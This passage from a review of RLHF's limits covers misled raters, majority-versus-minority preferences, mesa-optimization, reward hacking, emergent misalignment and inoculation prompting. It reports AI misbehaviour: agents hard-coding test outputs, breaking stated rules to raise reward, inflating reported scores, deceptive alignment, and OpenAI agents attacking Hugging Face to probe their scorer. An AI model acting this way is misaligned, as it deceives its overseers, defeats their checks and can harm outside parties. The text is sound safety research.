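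Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for cases where the policy earns more reward by increasing how much raters overestimate its work. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. They also describe the opposite failure, *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating its work. For example, if raters think an empty log means nothing happened, the assistant learns to print a long progress report that the user would rather not see.

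They prove that, if the same course of events always produces the same observations, a policy that only looks best to raters must show at least one of these failures compared with a policy that is actually best. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and raters who choose sensibly given what they believe, so ordinary human error would be an additional problem. The result also applies to DPO, which learns from the same misinformed choices.

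One remedy is to add a model of what raters see and believe to the training method. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of their software examples. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in all four, and the corrected method found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons did not determine the right answer. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the developer cannot learn from any number of comparisons how much raters would mind the suppression.

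Giving raters full information doesn't always help either. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and others in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. The time pressure in Wen and colleagues' experiment therefore can't be the whole reason that raters approve wrong answers. When an assistant's log runs to thousands of lines, showing raters all of it may only replace the tractable problem of missing information with the fundamental problem that people are poor at evaluating difficult work.

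The usual reply is to give raters an AI assistant. In one proposal, debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Casper and colleagues object that a developer would first need to know that the assistant is aligned. They also report experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback in up to 10%, 22% and 46% of cases.

The first objection seems too strong for some kinds of help. If a critic points to a missing citation or a failing line of code, the rater can check the claim without having to trust the critic. Such help could catch many errors that raters now miss. It is much less useful when the criticism is no easier to check than the original answer.

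### When a mild majority outvotes a harmed minority

Even raters who judge perfectly may want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. After training on their feedback, the chatbot stops mentioning it. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to see how they could afford college.

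To put numbers on such a case, suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but only by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 40% are worse off with A by a full point. Averaged over everybody, A is worse than B by 0.34. If all raters simply choose the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.41$$

in favour of A. The gap would be the same if the minority lost only 0.01, because the comparisons record which answer each person chose and nothing about how much it mattered.

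Siththaranjan and colleagues consider more than two answers. If every pair is compared equally often, the learned reward ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that here means the average share of comparisons an answer wins. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average benefit even when most raters choose the more beneficial answer in every pair. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are.

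The Borda rule also gives raters a reason to vote insincerely. A rater who slightly prefers A to B can help A by voting against B when it is paired with an answer they consider worse, which lowers B's share of wins.

It isn't obvious that strong feelings should count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Counting each choice equally at least limits how much one fanatical rater can influence the result. In the Pell Grant case, the argument for the minority rests on what they stand to lose, which a developer can find out without asking raters how strongly they feel.

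### How much the comparisons reveal

The result changes if people with weak preferences sometimes pick the answer that benefits them less. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, picking A over B with probability $\sigma(c\,(u_A - u_B))$, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the benefits of the two answers to that person, between 0 and 1, and $c$ measures how decisively people choose. At $c = 5$, members of the mild majority pick A only 62% of the time, while the minority pick B 99% of the time. A then wins just 38% of all comparisons, and the fitted reward favours B. At $c = 50$, the majority almost always pick A, which again wins 60% of comparisons.

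Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss by *distortion*, the average benefit of the best available policy divided by that of the policy a method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{c}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-c}}{1-e^{-c}}$$

even with an unlimited number of people. This is 1.08 at $c = 1$ and 2.53 at $c = 5$, so with fairly decisive raters the best method can still leave people with only about 40% of the benefit they could have had.

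RLHF and DPO have the same guarantee, which is worse than this minimum. With a limit on KL divergence, their distortion can grow exponentially with $c$. Suppose answer A is better on average than answer B, but most comparisons in the data involve a third answer, C, which the reference model almost never gives. The rewards of A and B then depend mainly on how often each beats C, so a few people who love B can lift its reward above A's. The policy can't move far enough from the reference model to give C, so it gives B instead of A. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the reference model, as they often roughly do in practice.

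Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, achieves the minimum. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat in more than half of comparisons, rather than reducing the comparisons to one score per answer. This is a different objective, so the result is consistent with the view that PPO and DPO are interchangeable. It shows that a developer who worries about disagreement has more to gain from changing the objective than from choosing between those two. However, the bounds describe worst cases for a single prompt and give little indication of how large the loss is for typical questions.

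### How strong optimisation removes the minority answer

For the raters who choose decisively, the fitted reward gap is 0.41 in favour of A. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, so stronger optimisation (a smaller β) makes B rarer. The table shows how often the best policy gives A, depending on β and on how often the reference model gave it.

| β | Reference gives A 10% of the time | 50% | 90% |
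|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3% | 60.0% | 93.1% |
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| 0.1 | 86.5% | 98.3% | 99.8% |

If the policy starts out equally likely to give A or B, training leads it to give A 60% of the time at β = 1, matching the raters, and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. Compared with always giving B, the average person loses 0.20 at β = 1 and 0.33 at β = 0.1. Stronger optimisation therefore leaves the average person worse off, even though the reward model is the same in both cases and predicts the raters' choices perfectly.

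Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case *preference collapse*. They stress that the reference model adds its own bias, as the outer columns of the table show. At β = 1, a model that started out giving B 90% of the time hardly changes when raters favour A by 60 to 40.

When a group is split evenly between A and B, GRPO pushes towards A about five times as hard as an optimiser that uses the raw rewards, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without a KL penalty, a model trained to the optimum gives A every time, whichever optimiser is used.

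Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety, the negative logarithm of the response's probability. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which gives A exactly 60% of the time regardless of the reference model. They apply the term only to responses that resemble natural language, because the policy would otherwise spread probability over gibberish. They trained both versions with PPO, and their measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model. The new term is meant to reduce this mismatch, so the test shows that the method works as designed but not that it serves users better.

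Matching the raters' proportions is also an odd goal for many questions. If 60% of raters recognise the correct answer to a factual question, an assistant that matches them will give the wrong one 40% of the time. Casper and colleagues point out that a model that assigns 90% probability to "yes" should always answer "probably". Even for matters of taste, sampling gives the minority the harmful answer 60% of the time, because the policy still has no information about who is asking.

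### Several rewards, or written principles

An assistant that knew who was asking could give A to the majority and B to the minority. In the example, this leaves the average person 0.06 better off than always giving B, and it works at any β. Personalised rewards are meant to achieve this. They require information that a student may not want to reveal, though an assistant can often ask for it. They could also make sycophancy worse, since a reward fitted to a user who likes being told they are right will favour telling them so.

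A developer can also model disagreement without knowing which raters belong to which group. In 2025 Halpern and colleagues proposed learning a set of reward functions in which, for any pair of answers, the share of functions that score one answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead use a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or applied different standards.

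They tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. When the team scored each response by the low end of its range of possible scores, that figure fell to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. These figures describe the reward model's rankings, and an assistant trained with that model might improve by less. But they show that part of a chatbot's vulnerability can come from merging two standards into one score, which the developer can correct without changing the optimiser.

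Written principles, as in Constitutional AI, are another way to avoid relying on majority preferences. A developer can instruct the judge to reward mentioning financial aid whenever cost may matter, even if most users find it tedious. This answers the Pell Grant objection well if somebody thought of the case, but somebody also has to decide which principles to include. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) proposes using social choice theory, the study of how groups reach collective decisions, to combine diverse preferences into a representative constitution. The theory would also help decide who gives feedback and what kind they give.

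Theorists have since applied this approach to many training methods. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, describes conditions under which alignment methods provably violate desirable properties of a voting rule, and concludes that alignment partly means finding fair principles for including people's different values. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* goes further and claims that no RLHF system can be highly representative, feasible to train and robust all at once. Highly representative here means an error of at most 1%, so a system could miss that standard and still be far fairer than present ones. Casper and colleagues make a similar point about democracies, which don't satisfy everybody but tend to be more acceptable than the alternatives.

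### Whether preferences are values

All these remedies still try to satisfy preferences, only more fairly or with better information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against defining alignment as maximising the satisfaction of one person's preferences, or of many people's combined preferences. A preference between two answers is at best a rough sign of what someone values. A user may prefer the reply that praises their business plan but care far more about whether the business survives, and a thumbs-up records only the preference. The paper proposes that an assistant should instead meet standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

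A defender of preferences can answer that developers should use better ones, such as what users would want on reflection or after a month. OpenAI moved in this direction when it promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) replies that people form their preferences partly through the interaction itself. A system can then score well either by respecting what people want or by changing it, and satisfaction scores don't show which it did. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, for example, people rated approving replies more highly, and those replies also left them surer that they were in the right.

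The argument is a good reason not to define good behaviour by ratings, but it is less helpful as a guide to training. A developer who trains an assistant to meet the standards of its role still needs people or AI judges to decide whether each answer meets them, and those judges can miss errors and disagree like any others. Documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec already resemble role standards more than summaries of preferences, although the companies wrote them without negotiating with everyone affected.

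Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest*, criticise both the values that developers name and how they measure them. Anthropic's researchers chose the title's three words partly because they are simple and memorable, according to the article's preprint, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). The aims behind these words can conflict. For example, a warm, human-sounding style may make an assistant pleasant to use while misleading people about what it is. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues want RLHF to be one component in a wider design that includes institutions and procedures through which people can settle such conflicts openly.

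Developers also shape the preferences they collect. Kreuter and co-authors argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest? RLHF as Survey Design and Content Moderation* that the preferences gathered in practice are neither free-form nor pluralistic. For InstructGPT, OpenAI selected labellers partly for their agreement with its researchers, and Casper and colleagues note that about half were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34. Changing the instructions or the labellers could turn a 60% majority into a minority before any optimiser runs. Casper and colleagues class this problem as tractable, since a developer can recruit and instruct raters differently.

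### RLHF as a first step

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, concedes much of this. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a forum post about the survey by Casper and colleagues, quotes him as calling RLHF a "basic solution" that was meant to make it easier to work on harder problems, such as debate. In 2023 he defended his research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that in the simplest plausible strategies for alignment, people evaluate what a model does, with help where needed, and train it to do what they rate highly. In his view, researchers had to make the basic version work before they could study how it fails. He doesn't regard every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment.

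This defence is strong against the charge that RLHF was a mistake from the start, because researchers learned much of what they know about over-optimisation and misled raters by running RLHF and examining the results. The defence is not a reason to rely on RLHF alone for systems whose work people can't judge, and Christiano doesn't claim it is.

Christiano's critics also object to the side effects of RLHF. He argues that RLHF mattered little to the commercial value of language models at the time, because imitation learning works nearly as well. A commenter on his post replies that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success set off a race between companies, which the commenter guesses added about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. The commenter's comparison of the two models leaves out supervised fine-tuning, which OpenAI also used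 for ChatGPT. But labellers did prefer InstructGPT to a model trained by imitation alone, so Christiano may have underestimated how much RLHF would add to a product.

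## The objection that good conduct in chat need not carry over to other tasks

Even if a reward judged every chat answer perfectly, training would apply it only to the policy's responses to the training prompts. Some critics therefore worry less about how the model behaves in chat than about how it behaves elsewhere, especially as an *agent*, which takes many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line.

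### What the training objective leaves open

Two policies that respond identically to every training prompt score the same on the objective, even if one is careful and the other reckless in agentic tasks. A larger β doesn't help, because the KL penalty measures distance from the reference model on those same prompts.

Training on chats can still affect other tasks because the model uses the same parameters for both. This may be welcome, as when a model learns to decline kinds of dangerous requests that were absent from its training, or unwelcome, as with the spread of ChatGPT's goblins.

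### Learned goals

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues based an argument about goals on this gap. They use "optimizer" more broadly than this report does, for any system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A training algorithm is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. A person designed the bottle cap to keep water in the bottle, but the cap isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything.

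A trained network might only apply learned rules of thumb, or it might compare possible plans and pick the one that best serves some objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind of network a *mesa-optimizer*. Its objective is whichever one happened to emerge during training and produce good results on the training tasks, not one the developer wrote.

Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish between them. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that learned the second objective skilfully navigates to a red object instead of a door. They call such an agent *pseudo-aligned* and warn that a model's abilities may generalise when its objective does not.

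A similar ambiguity can arise in chat. If the judges are careful, "give a correct answer" and "give an answer that the judge accepts" earn nearly the same reward. The two goals lead to different behaviour when an agent can change what the judge sees, as in the earlier example of the assistant that hid its error messages.

Critics who say that preferences are the wrong target are concerned with *outer alignment*, the match between the reward and what people want. Hubinger and colleagues add *inner alignment*, the match between the reward and the model's learned objective. A developer could achieve outer alignment without inner alignment. In the most worrying case, *deceptive alignment*, a model understands what training rewards and pursues it only as a means to some other end. Its good conduct during training would then be poor evidence of how it will behave later.

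The argument establishes that this is possible, but not how likely it is. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions under which networks become mesa-optimizers are very poorly understood, and that preventing mesa-optimizers from arising might be enough to avoid the problem. Whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on its internal structure, so grading its chat answers can't settle the question.

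### Reward as reinforcement

A rival account holds that training a model with rewards need not make reward its goal. In REINFORCE and PPO, the reward only sets the size and direction of each update, and the policy need not receive it as an input or represent it internally. If a developer rewards an assistant for fixing bugs, training strengthens whatever computations led to the fix, such as those involved in reading the error message closely.

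The two accounts agree that the reward doesn't determine a model's goals, but disagree about what a developer should aim for. For Hubinger and colleagues, a model is aligned if it robustly pursues the training objective and that objective is a good one. Defenders of the rival account think a model is unlikely to pursue the training objective itself and doesn't need to. They would ask which habits each reward will strengthen, rather than look for a reward that is safe to maximise. They also think a trained model is more likely to have many habits that depend on context than to search for ways to achieve one explicit objective.

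The term "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In one, a model finds an unintended solution, such as a program that hard-codes the outputs the tests expect. In the other, the model seeks the reward signal itself and would choose it over finishing the task. Nearly all the observed cases appear to be of the first kind. The two are hard to tell apart in tests because both motives can lead to the same action. Written reasoning may not settle the question either, since a model that mentions "a high score" may only mean doing the job well.

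An early argument for this account no longer works for language models. The argument was that a network has no concept of reward when training begins, so there is no reasoning about reward for training to strengthen. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward and about AI systems that pursue it before reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons about what the grader will score highly and this earns a higher score, reinforcement learning can make such reasoning more common.

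The motive may matter little to a user, because if an agent rewrites the tests and leaves the bug in place, the program still doesn't work.

### When breaking the rules pays

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested what an agent learns from reinforcement learning when its instructions forbid the actions that earn the most reward. Each task can be completed within the rules, but at least one forbidden solution earns more reward than any permitted one. A program confirmed this by carrying out both kinds of solution with the agent's tools.

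In one type of task, the agent completes computing jobs and may send only a limited number of requests to an outside service, but the service accepts requests above the limit. In another, the agent repairs software and must publish evidence that the current version passes its checks, but the system also accepts an outdated report. The instructions state both rules.

Shen trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters using GRPO, rewarding it only for the work. On the computing jobs, the model got more real work done, but it also broke the rule much more often where the extra requests were forbidden. In the software task, the reported score rose almost to its maximum while the model did less actual repair. A developer who looked only at the reward would have seen an improvement in both cases.

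Even when tasks with such a conflict made up only a quarter of the training mix, the model profitably broke the rules in 97.9% of attempts at a computing task after 128 updates. Violations also appeared on tasks where the starting model had shown none, but they may have been present but rare before training. Most of these comparisons used 48 attempts, and a model that breaks a rule 2% of the time has a 38% chance of showing no violation in that many. Reinforcement learning is good at making rare, profitable behaviour common.

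GRPO may have helped speed up this change. In its original form, it ignores the size of the gap in reward, so it can reinforce a violation that raises the reward slightly as strongly as one that raises it a lot. RLOO would still push the model towards violations that raise the reward slightly, though perhaps more slowly.

### Paying for compliance

Shen's remedy changes the reward and keeps GRPO. A program checks the whole record of an attempt and subtracts a fixed penalty $\lambda$ if the agent broke a rule at any point, even if it repaired the damage later. Let $V_c$ be the highest reward available within the rules and $V_s$ the highest available by breaking them. The best policy obeys the rules when

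$$\lambda > V_s - V_c$$

If these rewards are 0.6 and 0.9, for example, any penalty above 0.3 is enough. Shen used a penalty of 1.

Shen tested the agents trained with this penalty on 32 new tasks in which the evidence needed for approval changed along the way. They completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for agents trained on the work reward alone. Both groups did all of the real work. When Shen gave the agents wider permissions, the ones trained with the penalty adapted, which suggests that they had learned more than to avoid certain actions altogether.

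These results support the view that broader safety training can close the gap between chat and other tasks, because the agents applied what they had learned about resource limits to a different kind of rule. But the penalty only partly corrected agents that had already learned to break the rules, so the timing of safety training may matter.

The method also needs a reliable check. If a checker catches a share $q$ of violations and each one caught is penalised by $\lambda$, the average penalty per violation is $q\lambda$. With the same rewards and a penalty of 1, breaking the rule still earns more reward on average than obeying it if the checker catches fewer than 30% of violations. Shen built the tasks so that a program could detect every violation. Many real instructions, such as not to share anything a client would consider private, are much harder to check.

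### From chat to agents

*ClawSafety* (2026) states the critics' claim as a hypothesis that safety learned in chat doesn't fully transfer to agents. It gives the example of a model trained on detailed safety reasoning that might refuse too many requests in chat but, when acting as an agent, still obey instructions an attacker has hidden in material it reads. This would be a concern for methods such as deliberative alignment, which teach a model to reason about safety.

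*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) provides evidence for and against this objection. Plaut used 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools. In each task, the user makes a legitimate request, and the danger lies in how the agent carries it out. An agent can do harm directly, whereas a bad answer in chat does harm only if the user acts on it.

Plaut trained models for safety on these tasks and then for helpfulness, and 84% of the safety gains persisted. If safety training had raised a score from 40 to 90, for example, the score after helpfulness training would have been 82. He had expected helpfulness training to undo much of the safety training, as earlier research had found in chat.

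*ClawSafety* cites this result in support of its hypothesis because the trade-off between safety and helpfulness differed from the one in chat, but the difference was reassuring. The large effect of Plaut's safety training is stronger evidence for the critics. All four of his starting models had already gone through their developers' safety training, which had evidently left much room for improvement on agentic tasks. His results suggest that developers need to train directly for safety in agentic work, and that such training can last.

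### A character learned in pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) also gives optimists a reason to think good conduct might carry over. In this account, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, called the Assistant. If this account is right, the same character answers questions in chat and carries out tasks as an agent, so teaching it honesty in one setting should make it more honest in the other.

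Marks and colleagues at Anthropic say the idea is not new, and use it to predict how training generalises. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. They expect training to make the Assistant more like that character.

This would explain *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. The models then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Few competent and well-meaning programmers insert security holes unasked, so the examples are evidence that whoever writes the code has a worse character.

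A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such evidence could add up. Suppose the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the Assistant being well-meaning and 1% to its being malicious. Suppose also that a well-meaning character writes insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one example of such code raises the probability of a malicious character to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. Gradient descent doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but on this theory its effect is similar.

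The theory has some support from studies of models' internals and behaviour. Sparse autoencoders trained on a pretrained model usually still work on it after post-training, which suggests that post-training reuses existing concepts. When researchers strengthen features that are active where people in the pretraining text flatter someone, the Assistant flatters users. When researchers started a Claude model's reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but it is familiar from stories about dangerous AI.

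Most of this evidence fits the theory but doesn't rule out others. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant character explains an AI assistant's behaviour. On one view they discuss, the underlying model merely simulates the character and has no goals of its own. On another, the model plays the Assistant for its own reasons, and then the character's good conduct would reveal little about what the model might do. They also don't know how the answer depends on a model's size and training, so evidence from current assistants may not apply to models trained with much more reinforcement learning.

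Even if the theory is right, it is reassuring only when training does not reward bad conduct on other tasks, because rewarding an agent for cheating on a programming test would also shape the character that talks to users. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes recent evidence as suggesting that reward hacking generalises widely.

### Changing the training prompt

The persona theory suggests a simple remedy called *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer trains on the same responses but changes the prompt to include a request for the bad behaviour. If the user requests insecure code, writing it is a sign of obedience rather than malice. If both characters in the calculation above comply with such a request 95% of the time, the probability that the Assistant is malicious stays at 1%, however many examples the model is trained on. Marks and colleagues report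 that models trained on insecure code in this way do not become broadly misaligned.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) explains the effect without referring to characters. In a simplified version of its explanation, training adds only the difference between the behaviour the prompt already produces and the behaviour the reward favours. Suppose the model's usual level of flattery is 0.2 on some scale, and the reward pushes it to 0.9. Ordinary training adds 0.7. If a prompt that requests flattery already produces 0.8, training adds only 0.1. If half of that carries over to ordinary prompts, flattery there rises from 0.2 to 0.25.

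By the same arithmetic, if the model also learns something useful under the special prompt, such as giving correct answers, only half of that improvement carries over. Wichers and colleagues therefore keep their prompts simple, to help the useful part generalise. They also found that a prompt that brings out more of the bad behaviour before training tends to leave less of it afterwards, so a developer can compare prompts without an expensive training run.

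A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan and colleagues (2025), shows that some prompts can still bring out the bad behaviour. With no special instructions, their models rarely misbehaved. When the team told the models that they were evil, the misaligned behaviour returned. That instruction is unlikely in normal use, but instructions about writing code, such as "You write secure code", also brought back some of the misaligned behaviour. A developer could easily put that line in a coding assistant's system prompt.

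A clean result on standard chat tests is weak evidence that a bad habit has gone, because a remedy can hide the misbehaviour behind a trigger in the context, a danger that *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports similar problems when a test prompt resembles the inoculation prompt, even if the test prompt is harmless. It proposes using the inoculation prompt for only part of the training data, to narrow the set of triggers and preserve good traits. Deleting the examples with bad behaviour would avoid the triggers, but the model would also lose whatever it would have learned to do well from them.

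Inoculation prompting changes how a model behaves outside its training tasks, even though the optimiser and the training responses stay the same. Predicting that behaviour therefore requires knowing the instructions in the training prompts, as well as the loss functions and rewards that most comparisons of PPO and DPO describe.

### Developers' own records from 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to develop new tests and monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

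A more serious incident bears on whether models seek reward. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

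This is striking evidence that agents can work hard for a high score, but it doesn't settle the dispute about reward. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They couldn't choose between finishing the task and getting a high score, so we don't know which they would have preferred. METR's investigation also left out earlier incidents from training, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning taught them this behaviour.

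In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the proposed measures, including not rewarding reward hacks and, as in deliberative alignment, hiding a model's written reasoning from automated graders. OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

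OpenAI's proposal of a safety case for a training run is a notable change of emphasis, because it treats reinforcement learning itself as a possible source of danger, even before anyone uses the finished model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, likewise describes containing models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research and closely monitoring their internal use.

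### What specially built models can show

Many of the experiments on this question use models that researchers built to misbehave. Betley and colleagues chose training data full of security holes, and Shen made sure that breaking the rules was rewarded. Researchers can use such models to establish that a cause produces an effect and to compare remedies under equal conditions, but not to find out how often the effect occurs in a deployed assistant, whose developer was trying to prevent it.

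That would require knowing how often real training rewards misconduct. A model that breaks the rules in nearly every attempt after training on a mix with 25% conflicting tasks may behave quite differently after training on a mix with 0.1%. Shen cites studies that observed similar misalignment in production training environments, so the problem is not confined to artificial tasks. But a developer that checks its training tasks carefully may have far fewer conflicts than Shen's mix.

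Size is another difference. A larger model may find profitable violations that a model with 4 billion parameters would miss, but it may also understand the rules better, so it isn't obvious whether Shen's results overstate or understate the risk.

Outsiders could learn more from a developer's own models. According to the news site The Decoder, METR said after the Hugging Face incident that a thorough investigation would need enough access to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases. Ideally, the developer would also retrain the model without selected data. If an agent stopped attacking its scorer once the tasks that had rewarded cheating were removed, that would be much better evidence of the cause than a small test model or an incident report.
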